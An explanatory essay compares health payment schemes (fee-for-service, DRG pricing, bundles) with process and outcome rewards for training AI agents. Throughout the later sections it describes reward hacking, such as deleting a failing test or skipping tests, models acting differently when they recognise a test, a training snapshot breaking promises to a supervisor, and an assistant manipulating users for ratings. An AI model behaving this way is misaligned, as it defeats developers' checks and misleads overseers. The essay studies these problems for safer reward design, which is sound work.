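# Reward per step or per outcome: what health payment reform shows about supervising AI agents

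## How providers are paid and how AI agents are rewarded

A provider payment system is the set of rules by which an insurer or government pays hospitals, doctors and other suppliers of care. The rules vary widely between countries, but they all have to define what a single payment covers, such as one injection, one day in hospital, one operation and the stay around it, or a year of a person's care. Since the early 1980s, many health systems have moved towards paying hospitals one price for a whole case, and economists have measured how hospitals and doctors responded.

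AI developers now face a similar choice. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It might search, open files or run code, and it reads the result of each action before taking the next. Developers train agents partly by trial and error, scoring their work with a numerical reward. They can reward each step, the finished result, or both.

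### Units of payment, from small to large

The smallest common unit of payment is the single service. Under fee-for-service, a provider receives a set fee for each service, so when a patient sees a doctor and has a test, there is one payment for the consultation, another for the test and perhaps a third for the nurse who administers it. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays doctors this way. According to the hip and knee surgeons' association AAHKS (2025), Medicare gives every service a number of "relative value units", which reflect the practitioner's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance, and multiplies the total by a national dollar amount. A total hip replacement in 2026 carries just under 35 units at about $33.60 each. The surgeon's average fee is $1,167, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *Summary of the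 2026 Medicare Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025).

The next larger unit of payment is the day. Medicare pays for inpatient psychiatric care this way, at a base rate of $892.87 a day (Federal Register, 2025). The hospital earns nothing more for an extra conversation or blood test on a given day, but it earns another day's payment if the patient stays an extra day. One exception is electroconvulsive therapy, for which Medicare pays a separate $673.85 per treatment.

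Episode-based payment means paying one price for a whole case, however many services it takes. For hospitals, this price is usually set by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital case defined mainly by diagnosis and procedure. The services included in the price vary by country. *Provider Payment Systems and Incentives* (Acquatella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that a US hospital's DRG payment does not cover the surgeon, who bills separately, whereas France and Germany include hospital doctors' services in the price.

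Bundled payment is episode-based payment that covers the hospital case and also care by other providers for a set period, such as 30 or 90 days after discharge. In January 2026, Medicare began a five-year test of bundles for five kinds of surgery, including heart bypass and spinal fusion. In *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announces a mandatory nationwide bundle for hip, knee and ankle replacements from 1 January 2028. According to AAHKS's (2026) summary of the spring 2026 proposal, the costs that count towards an episode in the five-surgery test include inpatient and outpatient procedures, and the items and services that Medicare's hospital and medical insurance pay for during the episode.

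Capitation covers still more care with a single payment, a fixed sum per person per year (or month), whether or not that person falls ill. Dutch office-based doctors receive much of their income this way. The broadest form is a global budget, which pays an organisation one sum for everything it does.

Acquatella and colleagues call this scale "aggregation" and distinguish it from two other dimensions. The first is the cost basis, meaning whether the payer fixes the price beforehand from predicted costs or settles up afterwards from actual ones. The second is generosity, or how much the payer pays. A low enough price weakens the incentive for quality under almost any unit of payment. These dimensions are easy to confuse, and the most famous health payment reform changed two of them at once.

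### Medicare's 1983 reform

Before 1983 Medicare reimbursed hospitals for the "reasonable costs" of treating its patients. This was cost reimbursement rather than fee-for-service, because hospitals recovered what they had spent instead of collecting a listed fee for each item, but it influenced behaviour in much the same way. According to *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*, a history of for-profit health care, hospitals and their doctors had an incentive to keep patients in bed longer because longer stays brought in more revenue. Milton Roemer, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, summarized this in 1968 as "a bed built is a bed filled".

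In 1982, Congress tightened the limits on reimbursable costs and told the health department to plan a system of prices set in advance. The plan could use an existing classification, diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which Robert Fetter and John Thompson at Yale had developed in the 1970s to describe a hospital's "products." New Jersey had been paying hospitals by DRG since 1980. President Reagan signed the federal version into law in April 1983, and it took effect that October.

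The Senate Finance Committee (1983) explained in its report on the bill that Medicare would pay hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case. A hospital that spent less would keep the difference, and one that spent more would absorb the loss. Hospitals could not charge patients more than the ordinary deductibles and coinsurance. The committee expected this arrangement to make hospitals more efficient. An early review cited by Acquatella and colleagues found that costs and the intensity of care did fall, but it was largely inconclusive about harm to quality.

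The reform widened the unit of payment to the whole stay and stopped basing the price on each hospital's own spending. Comparing hospitals before and after 1983 therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

The price itself comes from a short formula, which MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) sets out (MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare):

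payment = base rate × DRG weight, then adjustments

The base rate is a national dollar amount. The weight is how much Medicare expects patients in a category to cost relative to patients in all categories. Medicare assigns the category mainly by the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. There were 772 categories in fiscal year 2026, many of which differed from another only in whether the patient had a complication or a further illness, and how serious it was.

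Take DRG 470, a major hip or knee replacement without a major complication or accompanying illness. Its weight in fiscal 2026 was 1.9289 and the operating base rate was $6,753:

$6,753 × 1.9289 ≈ $13,026

A parallel calculation for buildings and equipment, with a base of $524, adds about $1,011. This brings the unadjusted price to roughly $14,037, whether the patient stays one night or four. Ballad Health (2026) lists a typical cost of $14,311 for this category at one of its hospitals. With cost and price this close, whether the hospital makes money on a case can depend on one avoidable night.

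Medicare then adjusts the payment, first for local wages. If wages in a hospital's area are 20 per cent above the national average, Medicare multiplies 66 per cent of the hospital's operating base by 1.2, which raises the operating payment for this case to about $14,745. Medicare also adds a percentage for teaching hospitals and for hospitals with many low-income patients. A hospital that transfers a patient early to another facility may receive a daily rate instead of the full price.

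Medicare adds some cost reimbursement to the fixed price, but only for very expensive cases. In fiscal 2026 it paid 80 per cent of a hospital's costs beyond a threshold, which for most categories was the normal payment plus $40,397. Suppose a knee replacement goes badly wrong and costs the hospital $70,000, but stays in DRG 470. With no other adjustments, the threshold is about $54,434, Medicare adds about $12,453, and the hospital still loses more than $43,000.

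Medicare still calculates inpatient payments the same way. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) puts the operating base at about $6,849 for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Binkowski, Fout and colleagues (2026) counted 6.5 million inpatient stays and $104.6 billion in payments for 2024. More than 25 other countries have followed, by the count in *Physicians′ and Hospital Administrators′ Perspectives of Diagnosis‐Related Groups (DRGs) in High‐Income Countries*, though their versions differ widely in scope and design.

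### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them (the reward), and changes to score higher.

For a language-model agent the cycle begins with a task, x. It might be a software project with a failing test and an instruction to repair the fault. The agent then takes a step. It writes some text, usually including a command such as a request to open a file, and the computer returns a result. Call the agent's action at step t a_t and the returned result o_t. The agent chooses each action in the light of everything so far, and it continues until it declares the task finished or runs into a limit. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps an AI agent takes on one task:

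τ = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_T, o_T)

T, the number of steps, may be three or several hundred.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which the notation lumps together as θ. Given the history h_t up to step t, the model assigns a probability π_θ(a_t | h_t) to each possible action. Training consists of changing θ. After the agent has produced a batch of trajectories, the training algorithm makes the actions that did better than usual more probable and the others less so. In its simplest form the update is

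change in θ ∝ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a_t more likely. The number A_t, called the advantage, sets how far to move them in that direction, and a negative value moves them the opposite way. The two reward schemes differ in how they calculate A_t.

An outcome reward, R, is a training reward given once per trajectory, for the final result. In a software repair task, R = 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and R = 0 otherwise. In a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each step t of an attempt gets an advantage A_t = R − (average R), where the average is over all the attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and every step in a failed one gets −0.25.

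The update strengthens every step of a successful attempt. If the agent took a pointless detour through an irrelevant file, the update strengthens that detour as much as the edit that fixed the fault.

A process reward is a training reward given for individual steps, according to how good each one is judged to be. Here each step t has its own reward r_t, which may come from a human grader or from a second model trained to score steps. The algorithm adds up the rewards from step t onwards and subtracts b_t, the total the agent usually collects from that point:

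A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T) − b_t

Suppose the successful attempt had four steps and a grader scored them 1, 0, 1 and 1, with the zero for the detour. The agent's rewards from the second step on add up to 2. If they usually add up to 2.5 from there, the detour gets an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely, even though the attempt succeeded.

The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working out which steps in a trajectory caused its good or bad result. With an outcome reward, the algorithm can do this only by combining evidence from many attempts. Over thousands of them, a useless detour appears about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it roughly cancel. This takes a lot of attempts when trajectories are long and successes are rare. With process rewards, a grader immediately judges which steps were good,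 but training then builds the grader's mistakes into the model's weights.

The two schemes are also ends of one scale. If r_t is zero for every step except the last, and r_T equals R, the process reward becomes an outcome reward. Between these ends, a developer could reward stages of a task, such as finding the fault and then repairing it, much as a payer can pay by the day or by the stay.

Under any of these schemes, the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, an agent can earn R = 1 by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. Earning a high reward without serving the reward's intended purpose is called reward hacking.

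### Four distortions and the size of the unit

Health economists have long had names for the corresponding problems with payment. Overprovision is providing more services or steps than a case needs because each one earns a reward. Stinting is giving a case less care or effort than it needs because the payment is the same either way. Cream-skimming is taking cases that cost little or are easy relative to the payment and avoiding the others. Upcoding is recording a case as more severe or complex than the provider would if payment did not depend on the record.

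Which of these problems a payer gets depends a good deal on the size of the unit of payment. Acquatella and colleagues associate overprovision with separate payment for every test and treatment, and expect stinting and cream-skimming where one sum covers a great deal of care. Upcoding depends more on how the payer sorts cases into categories. A joint replacement with a major complication or accompanying illness falls into DRG 469, for which Epstein Becker & Green give a 2026 price of $20,483. That is about $7,460 more than DRG 470 pays, and a single secondary diagnosis in the patient's record can move a case from 470 to 469.

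A smaller unit of payment therefore discourages stinting but encourages overprovision, and a larger unit does the reverse. The designer of an AI agent's training faces the same tradeoff in deciding how much work each reward should cover.

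## What corresponds to what, and where the comparison breaks

Fee-for-service resembles process rewards because both apply to a single step, and DRG payment resembles outcome rewards because both apply to a whole case. Each match is only partial, because payment schemes differ in more than the size of the unit.

### Three separate choices

Anyone who designs a payment scheme or a training reward makes at least three choices. They choose how large a unit to pay for or reward. They choose what the payment or reward depends on, which could be the volume of work, someone's judgment of how good a step was, the completion of a case, or a checked result. And they choose who bears the cost of extra work, such as another scan or night in hospital.

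Medicare's 1983 reform widened the unit of payment, fixed prices in advance, and shifted the cost of an extra night's stay from Medicare to the hospital.

The size of the payment unit is often tied to who bears the costs. Quinn (2015), in *The 8 Basic Payment Methods in Health Care*, sorted payment methods by their unit, from a salary or budget for a period of time to a percentage of the provider's charges, and found that financial risk shifts gradually from provider to payer along the list. But a payer can separate the two. In the five-surgery test that Medicare began in January 2026, providers still bill for each service, while Medicare holds the hospital responsible for the cost of the whole episode. *Revisiting the Eight Basic Payment Methods in Health Care* (Beauvais, Ramamonjiarivelo and colleagues, 2026) describes such schemes as combining a per-service unit of payment with a per-episode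 unit of accountability. *A typology for provider payment systems in health care* similarly separates whether a provider's income varies with its activity from whether payment follows its actual costs.

A hospital on DRG payment keeps what it saves by doing less, which gives it a reason to stint on care. An AI agent in training keeps none of the savings from taking fewer steps, so it has no such reason unless the developer adds one. An outcome reward of 1 is the same whether the agent took four steps or forty. The developer pays for the computing during training and customers pay for it afterwards, sometimes more than they intended. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up an entire course's budget.

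Developers can make an agent economise on steps by capping their number or by deducting from the reward for each one. Suppose a final check of the work takes ten steps and raises the chance of success from 80 to 85 per cent. Under an outcome reward of 1 for success, the check adds 0.05 to the expected reward, so training encourages it. If the developer deducts 0.01 per step, the ten steps subtract 0.10, which outweighs the gain. Training then discourages the check, and the agent has the same incentive as the hospital to leave things out.

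### Process and outcome in medicine

Medicine has its own distinction between process and outcome. The physician Avedis Donabedian, in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), asked what an assessor should examine to tell good care from bad. Process, in the short definitions that *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* quotes from him, means the "activities that constitute health care", such as diagnosis and treatment. Outcomes are the changes in people, such as recovery or survival, that result from that care. (He had a third category, structure, for facilities, equipment and staff.)

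Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of care, but he listed several reasons to use them carefully. Much besides medical care affects whether a patient recovers, and some outcomes take decades to appear. An assessor also cannot tell from a bad outcome which part of the care was to blame, which is the same problem as credit assignment. Judgments of process were "less stable and less final", he wrote, but they came closer to showing whether a doctor had practised properly. He also did not sharply separate process from outcome, since care is a chain in which each intermediate result is a means to the next. A developer who rewards an agent for locating a fault, before it has repaired anything, is rewarding an intermediate result of this kind.

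Payers now use both kinds of measure. A payer might give doctors a bonus for monitoring diabetic patients' blood sugar, which is process, or for a low rate of surgical complications, which is an outcome. As Beauvais and colleagues observe, such schemes mostly adjust an existing payment and seldom replace it. They fit into one table with the other four:

| Scheme | Usual unit | What payment or reward depends on | Who bears the cost of extra work |
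|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | One service | Delivering the service | The payer, through another fee |
| DRG payment | One hospital stay | Treating a case of that type | The hospital |
| Pay for process measures | A provider's patients over a period | Taking the recommended steps | Depends on the main payment |
| Pay for results | A provider's patients over a period | Measured outcomes | Depends on the main payment |
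| Process reward | One step | A grader's judgment of the step | The developer, unless the reward includes a charge |
| Outcome reward | One trajectory | Passing a check on the final result | The developer, unless the reward includes a charge |

A doctor paid fee-for-service collects the fee even for a pointless test, so the true counterpart for an agent would be a fixed bonus for every search. A process reward is different because it can score a pointless search at zero, provided the grader recognizes that the search was pointless.

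Similarly, DRG payment differs from an outcome reward because it does not depend on whether a new knee works, although Medicare has separate programmes that adjust hospitals' payments for quality. A developer who copied DRG payment would reward an agent for declaring a software repair finished, whether or not the software then ran.

A process reward is given for each step, like fee-for-service, but it depends on how the step was done, like a process measure. An outcome reward is given once for the whole task, like a DRG payment for a hospital stay, but it depends on the result, like pay for results. These differences limit what we can predict from the health evidence. If doctors on fee-for-service order too many tests, that is a good reason to worry about giving an agent a bonus for every step, but a weaker reason to worry about rewarding steps that a careful grader scores.

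If the grader is lax, a process measure turns back into payment for volume. *To improve quality, keep your eyes on the road* (Pimentel, Austin and Kachalia, 2020) describes a measure of whether hospitals advised patients to stop smoking. A hospital could satisfy it by adding one standard sentence to every discharge summary.

Outcome rewards have the same weakness, because they depend on a check that can be wrong. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small language models were trained to answer factual questions. In some runs the grader was an answer key. In others it was one of five language models, given the question and the answer but no reference answer. The researchers then recomputed the reward using the correct answers, because such a judge can accept a wrong answer.

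### A model need not want its reward

Even if a reward scheme matched a payment scheme exactly, a model might not respond to reward as a hospital responds to money. Payment works on hospitals because the people who run them want the money. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner wrote that reward in training "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. He argued that the resulting agent would not come to value the reward signal for its own sake.

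This distinction offers almost no protection against tricks the agent has already stumbled on. If one of eight attempts at a software repair earns R = 1 by deleting the failing test, and the others fail without cheating, training makes the deletion more likely even if the model has no beliefs about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how it is scored.

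Training can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred, which helps against tricks the agent has never tried. A hospital manager can read a new price list and change the hospital's plans the same day, but exploits that take foresight should be rarer in a model that simply repeats what worked.

That protection appears to weaken as training goes on. In a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the same team tested whether models act on beliefs about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty; the other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then got a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

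The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This behaviour is much closer to that of a manager reading the price list, but the result comes from one training run and is weak evidence about models after safety training.

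A developer cannot tell from high scores alone what kind of model has come out of training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a model that pursues reward, one with an unrelated long-term goal and one with a bundle of habits can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. On balance, this makes gaming somewhat less likely in a model than in a hospital, mainly early in training and where the exploit needs planning.

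### Ethics, private knowledge and refusal

Doctors are motivated by more than income, and foundational economic models of provider payment include altruism. Acquatella and colleagues note that systems with salaries or fixed hospital budgets often rely on this altruism to maintain quality. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen write that AI agents, by contrast, lack inherent common sense, values and standards to guide them when instructions are ambiguous. This difference should make AI agents more likely than doctors to game their rewards.

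A developer can program or train an AI agent's objective, which no payer can do to a surgeon, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as an advantage. But the reward changes the same weights that hold any values the developer has trained in. A badly chosen reward therefore edits the model directly, rather than just tempting it the way a badly chosen fee tempts a doctor. The scruples a model starts with are probably weaker protection than a profession's ethics if training keeps rewarding their violation.

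Less seems to be hidden from an AI developer than from an insurer. A provider knows the true cost of treating a patient, while the insurer has to estimate it from past cases or trust the provider's report. A developer can keep every command an agent issues and every result it gets back. But Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that much is still hidden when one AI agent delegates work to others. The supervising agent has not read everything its subordinates have read, cannot work out their behaviour from their weights, and may see only an explanation written after the fact.

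Some of this applies to a human developer too. An agent that has read 200 files may be the only one to have identified which of them matter, even if the developer has copies of them all. Complete logs make gaming less likely only to the extent that a person or program can interpret them well enough to act on them.

Doctors can refuse patients, but a model in training can't choose its tasks. Acquatella and colleagues report that many US doctors turn away patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in states where billing is more complex. Cream-skimming is less likely in training because the model can't do it in the most direct way, by choosing which cases to accept.

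But a developer can restore that freedom by rewarding an agent for declining. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a model received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the grader accepts the answer is above 0.5. This is sensible if the aim is to discourage guessing, but it also lets the model avoid hard questions that it could have answered. The researchers therefore counted how often each trained model said "I don't know" to questions that it had answered correctly before training. Even without such an option, an agent can give up early on a hard task and lose little reward if it would probably have failed anyway.

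### Replay, inspection and the force of training

For many software tasks, a developer can run an agent eight times from the same starting point and compare what happens with and without a suspicious step. Nobody can repeat a patient's treatment this way. Developers can also use programs or other models to review every step cheaply.

Donabedian's account of medical auditing gives a sense of how large this advantage is. Assessors relied on clinical records that were often sketchy and sometimes wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported a thickening of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from a common procedure; the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent. Having a colleague observe doctors directly avoided the problem of poor records, but doctors might behave differently when watched, and nobody knew how to measure that effect.

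AI agents may behave differently under observation too. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized a set-up as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it thinks it is being observed. Researchers at OpenAI reported that by the end of one phase of training, some of this reasoning was so elaborate that they found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in training. An agent is still far easier to audit than a hospital. Replay and inspection make gaming less likely, so long as the developer checks the agent's actions and does not rely on its explanations.

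Training pushes in the opposite direction. If an agent finds a loophole once in a thousand attempts, a single pass through 1,000 tasks with eight attempts at each will produce about eight examples, and the algorithm will strengthen every one that earns an above-average reward. No hospital experiments on that scale. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes many recent cases that look deliberate, and in several of its sources, exploits became longer and more complex.

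Developers can limit gaming during training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* used runs of only 120 training steps and a penalty that kept the model close to its original version. A developer who notices a loophole can also stop, repair the check and restart from an earlier copy of the model, while Medicare cannot rerun a year. But someone has to notice the loophole first, and strong optimization will find flaws in a check that a hospital would never have come across. Of all the differences between the two settings, this stronger optimization probably increases the risk of gaming the most.

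### The economists' case

Economists study arrangements like these as principal-agent problems. A principal delegates work to an agent whose actions or knowledge are partly hidden and whose aims may differ from the principal's. Rauba and colleagues argue that when both conditions hold, the theory applies to AI agents as it does to employees. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen compare an AI agent to the utility-maximizing agent of economic theory, but add that how much the AI agent responds to incentives is less clear and depends on its training.

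Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go furthest. They adapt the multitask model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards whatever their employer can measure, and they start from five axioms:

- Work has several qualities, N of them.
- The evaluation covers only K of these, and K is smaller than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
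- The agent has a limited amount of effort, B.
- Tools interact, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

Doctors will recognize the second axiom. PNHP's *Reimbursing based on process and outcomes?* reproduces a 2010 exchange about pay for performance in which the physician Robert Centor asked how a payer could quantify accurate diagnosis, or a good balance between the treatments for five diseases.

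A further assumption carries much of the weight. Let e_i be the effort that goes into quality i, and g_i(e_i) the quality that results, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it maximized

Σ v_i · g_i(e_i), subject to Σ e_i ≤ B

where

v_i = λ r_i + (1 − λ) w_i if the evaluation covers quality i

v_i = (1 − λ) w_i if it does not

Here w_i is how much the developer cares about the quality, r_i is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The words "as if" are the reply to Turner, since Wang and Huang need the model only to act as the formula describes, not to want reward.

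A programming agent might have 100 units of effort to divide between passing the tests and making the code easy to maintain. The developer values both equally (w = 1 for each), the evaluation covers only the tests (r = 1), and λ = 0.5. Then v is 1 for passing the tests and 0.5 for maintainability. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 units into passing the tests and 20 into maintainability, but the developer would have wanted 50 for each. Wang and Huang prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into qualities outside the evaluation, which leaves the developer worse off.

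They also argue that tools make this worse. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and a hundred tools bring at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers three qualities per tool would then cover at most 55 per cent of the qualities with ten tools and 6 per cent with a hundred. They conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit.

That last step has a gap, because their main result compares the agent with the ideal for a given evaluation and does not show that narrower coverage is always worse. If the example had 100 equally valuable qualities, with only one in the evaluation and everything else unchanged, the developer's loss would fall from about 5 per cent of the ideal to about 0.5 per cent, because a single reward would compete with 99 other aims. If the weight on the tested quality also grew to 100, to match the combined value of all the qualities,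 the loss would be about 80 per cent. The prediction therefore depends on how strongly training rewards the qualities it measures.

Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything. They answer that a single number gives the agent only one direction to improve in, however sophisticated the evaluator. But they model the developer's aims as a weighted sum, which is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that sum would choose the ideal allocation. An outcome reward therefore fails to the extent that it stays the same when something the developer cares about gets worse, not merely because it is one number.

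The theory does not apply if the evaluation covers every quality, which Wang and Huang think is possible in formal verification, where a proof establishes that a program meets its specification. They only conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself. They also propose an experiment that involves giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. The results would help show whether the loss in practice is closer to 0.5 per cent or 80 per cent.

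## Rewarding each step: more steps than the task needs

A doctor paid a fee for each service gains from providing one more whenever the fee exceeds its cost to her. Suppose a scan pays $100, the practice spends $60 on staff and supplies, and the doctor values her time on it at $25. She gains $15 from a patient's fourth scan, just as she did from the first, because the fee doesn't fall as the scans become less useful.

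Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, put this into a model in which a doctor who supplies q units of care ends up with

U = (r − c) · q − e(q/γ) + α · b · q

Here r is the fee, c the running cost per unit, e the cost of the doctor's time, γ her productivity, b the health benefit of the last unit of care, and α how much she cares about that benefit. In the example, she does the scan even if b is zero, and refuses only if it would harm the patient enough that α · b falls below −$15.

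An AI agent in training loses no reward by taking another step unless the developer penalizes it, so any positive reward for a routine step works like a medical fee set above the cost of providing the service.

### What Medicare's 1997 fee changes did

Medicare adjusts its fees to doctors for local wages, rents and malpractice premiums. In 1997 it merged the 210 areas it used for these adjustments into 89. Wisconsin went from eight areas to one, while neighbouring Minnesota was already a single area. Fees generally rose in rural counties and fell in urban ones, and these changes had little to do with how ill the local patients were.

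Clemens and Gottlieb used this as a natural experiment, comparing counties in the states with mergers to similar counties elsewhere. Their data were the claims of 5 per cent of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. The fee changes were small, averaging 1.8 per cent where fees rose and 1.5 per cent where they fell.

Over the long run, a 2 per cent rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3 per cent more care, measured in Medicare's relative value units. Federal budget forecasters had assumed that doctors would provide more care when fees fell, making up for 30 to 50 per cent of the cut. The long-run estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval that runs from just below zero to above 3 per cent more care for each 1 per cent rise in fees. The estimate for the third and fourth years is larger and clearly above zero.

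The response came mostly from care that doctors could choose whether to give. Relatively elective procedures, such as cataract removal and colonoscopy, made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the response. Cancer procedures and dialysis hardly changed. Patients with a broken hip were no more likely to have it repaired when fees rose, but they did have more office visits. Clemens and Gottlieb's model predicts this pattern, because once every broken hip has been repaired, another repair helps nobody, and a doctor who cares at all about patients won't do one for a slightly higher fee.

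The number of services barely changed, but doctors moved towards more intensive ones, and some seem to have bought equipment to do so. Non-radiologists performed only 13 per cent of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in scanning. A scanner costs a lot to buy and little to run, so once a practice owns one, nearly the whole fee for each further scan is profit.

The extra care did little measurable good. Among about 810,000 patients with heart disease, a 1 per cent rise in fees brought roughly 0.9 per cent more care. Deaths within four years fell by about 0.06 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no change, and hospital admissions for heart attacks, if anything, rose slightly. Any gain in survival was among patients under 75, although care seemed to increase more for older patients. Insurance claims don't record pain or mobility, so the extra care may have had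 benefits that don't appear in these data.

Every doctor was on fee-for-service before and after, but the size of the fee varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the margin on each service drives the amount of care, but it does not compare fee-for-service with a single price per case. For someone training an AI agent, the closest lesson is about how large to make a step reward. If it is too large, the agent is likely to take more discretionary steps, such as another search or another look at a file.

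### What paying for each service does well

Fee-for-service also has the advantage of paying more for patients who need more care. A doctor who sees a patient with heart failure and diabetes thirty times collects thirty fees, but could lose money on the same patient under one fixed price. As long as each fee covers the cost of the service, the doctor has no financial reason to avoid costly patients or skip a useful test. Clemens and Gottlieb's data neither confirm nor refute this, because the number of patients who received care did not change with the fees.

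Step rewards help in a similar way on hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a difficult task eight times and fails every time. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, every attempt scores 0, which is also the average, so every step gets an advantage of 0. The agent learns nothing, even if one attempt got most of the way. A grader that scores each step can still reward one attempt for locating the fault and penalize another for searching the wrong folder.

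### Ought's argument for supervising process

The best-known safety argument for supervising steps is a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for Ought, the organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They described a spectrum that runs from systems people build out of steps they understand and supervise directly to systems an algorithm optimizes as a whole for their final results.

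Stuhlmüller and Byun's first premise is that supervising steps lets people use AI for tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as forecasts decades ahead, policy decisions and theoretical research. People already trust some work before seeing results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example was a literature review on whether to take iron supplements, in which a reader clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards the irrelevant or badly designed ones and combines the rest. The premise is sound where outcomes are unavailable, but it depends on breaking a long task into short pieces that someone can judge separately, which they call the fundamental problem to solve.

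The second premise is about safety. Any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. People may avoid this failure if they understand every component's role and have reasons to expect the component to fulfil it. But a step grader is also a measure. A system under pressure to score well can learn which steps look good, and a language model's scoring of a log of actions provides much less assurance than engineers' understanding of a telescope.

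Third, both approaches tend to become entrenched, outcome supervision much more so. Developers can nearly always improve a given metric by optimizing the whole system for it, but the parts then stop having separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that a process-based system could resist this by rejecting changes that make it harder to understand, but they conceded that this protection was narrower. One reader objected that the people maintaining such a system would face strong pressure to drop the rule. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to survive because developers can save money by reusing parts, such as a general vision component, in many products.

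The last premise was that nobody yet knew which approach the most powerful systems would use. From these four premises, Ought concluded that it was crucial to develop process supervision early, so that it would be a realistic option if outcome supervision went wrong. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, even with a little outcome optimization.

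### From word problems to step graders

Later that year, a team at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The team trained a model with 70 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and also trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step in the written working.

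Their most process-based recipe trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. The most outcome-based one had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them. At test time, both models wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

The two models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3 per cent for the imitating model and 23.5 per cent for the outcome-trained one. Outcome training needed only one to four tokens (word fragments) of human input per problem, while imitation needed hundreds. But the trace error was 11.4 per cent for imitation and 19.8 per cent for outcome training. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right answer of 12. The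 trace figures are noisy because they come from only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed.

Uesato and colleagues trained one grader on human judgments of each step and another only on whether the final answer was right. The second grader's scores agreed with the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to check the working because that was easier than solving the problem. Training the outcome-based model against such a grader, instead of directly on final answers, cut its trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent when a grader also picked the final solution. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where bad working seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant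 raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

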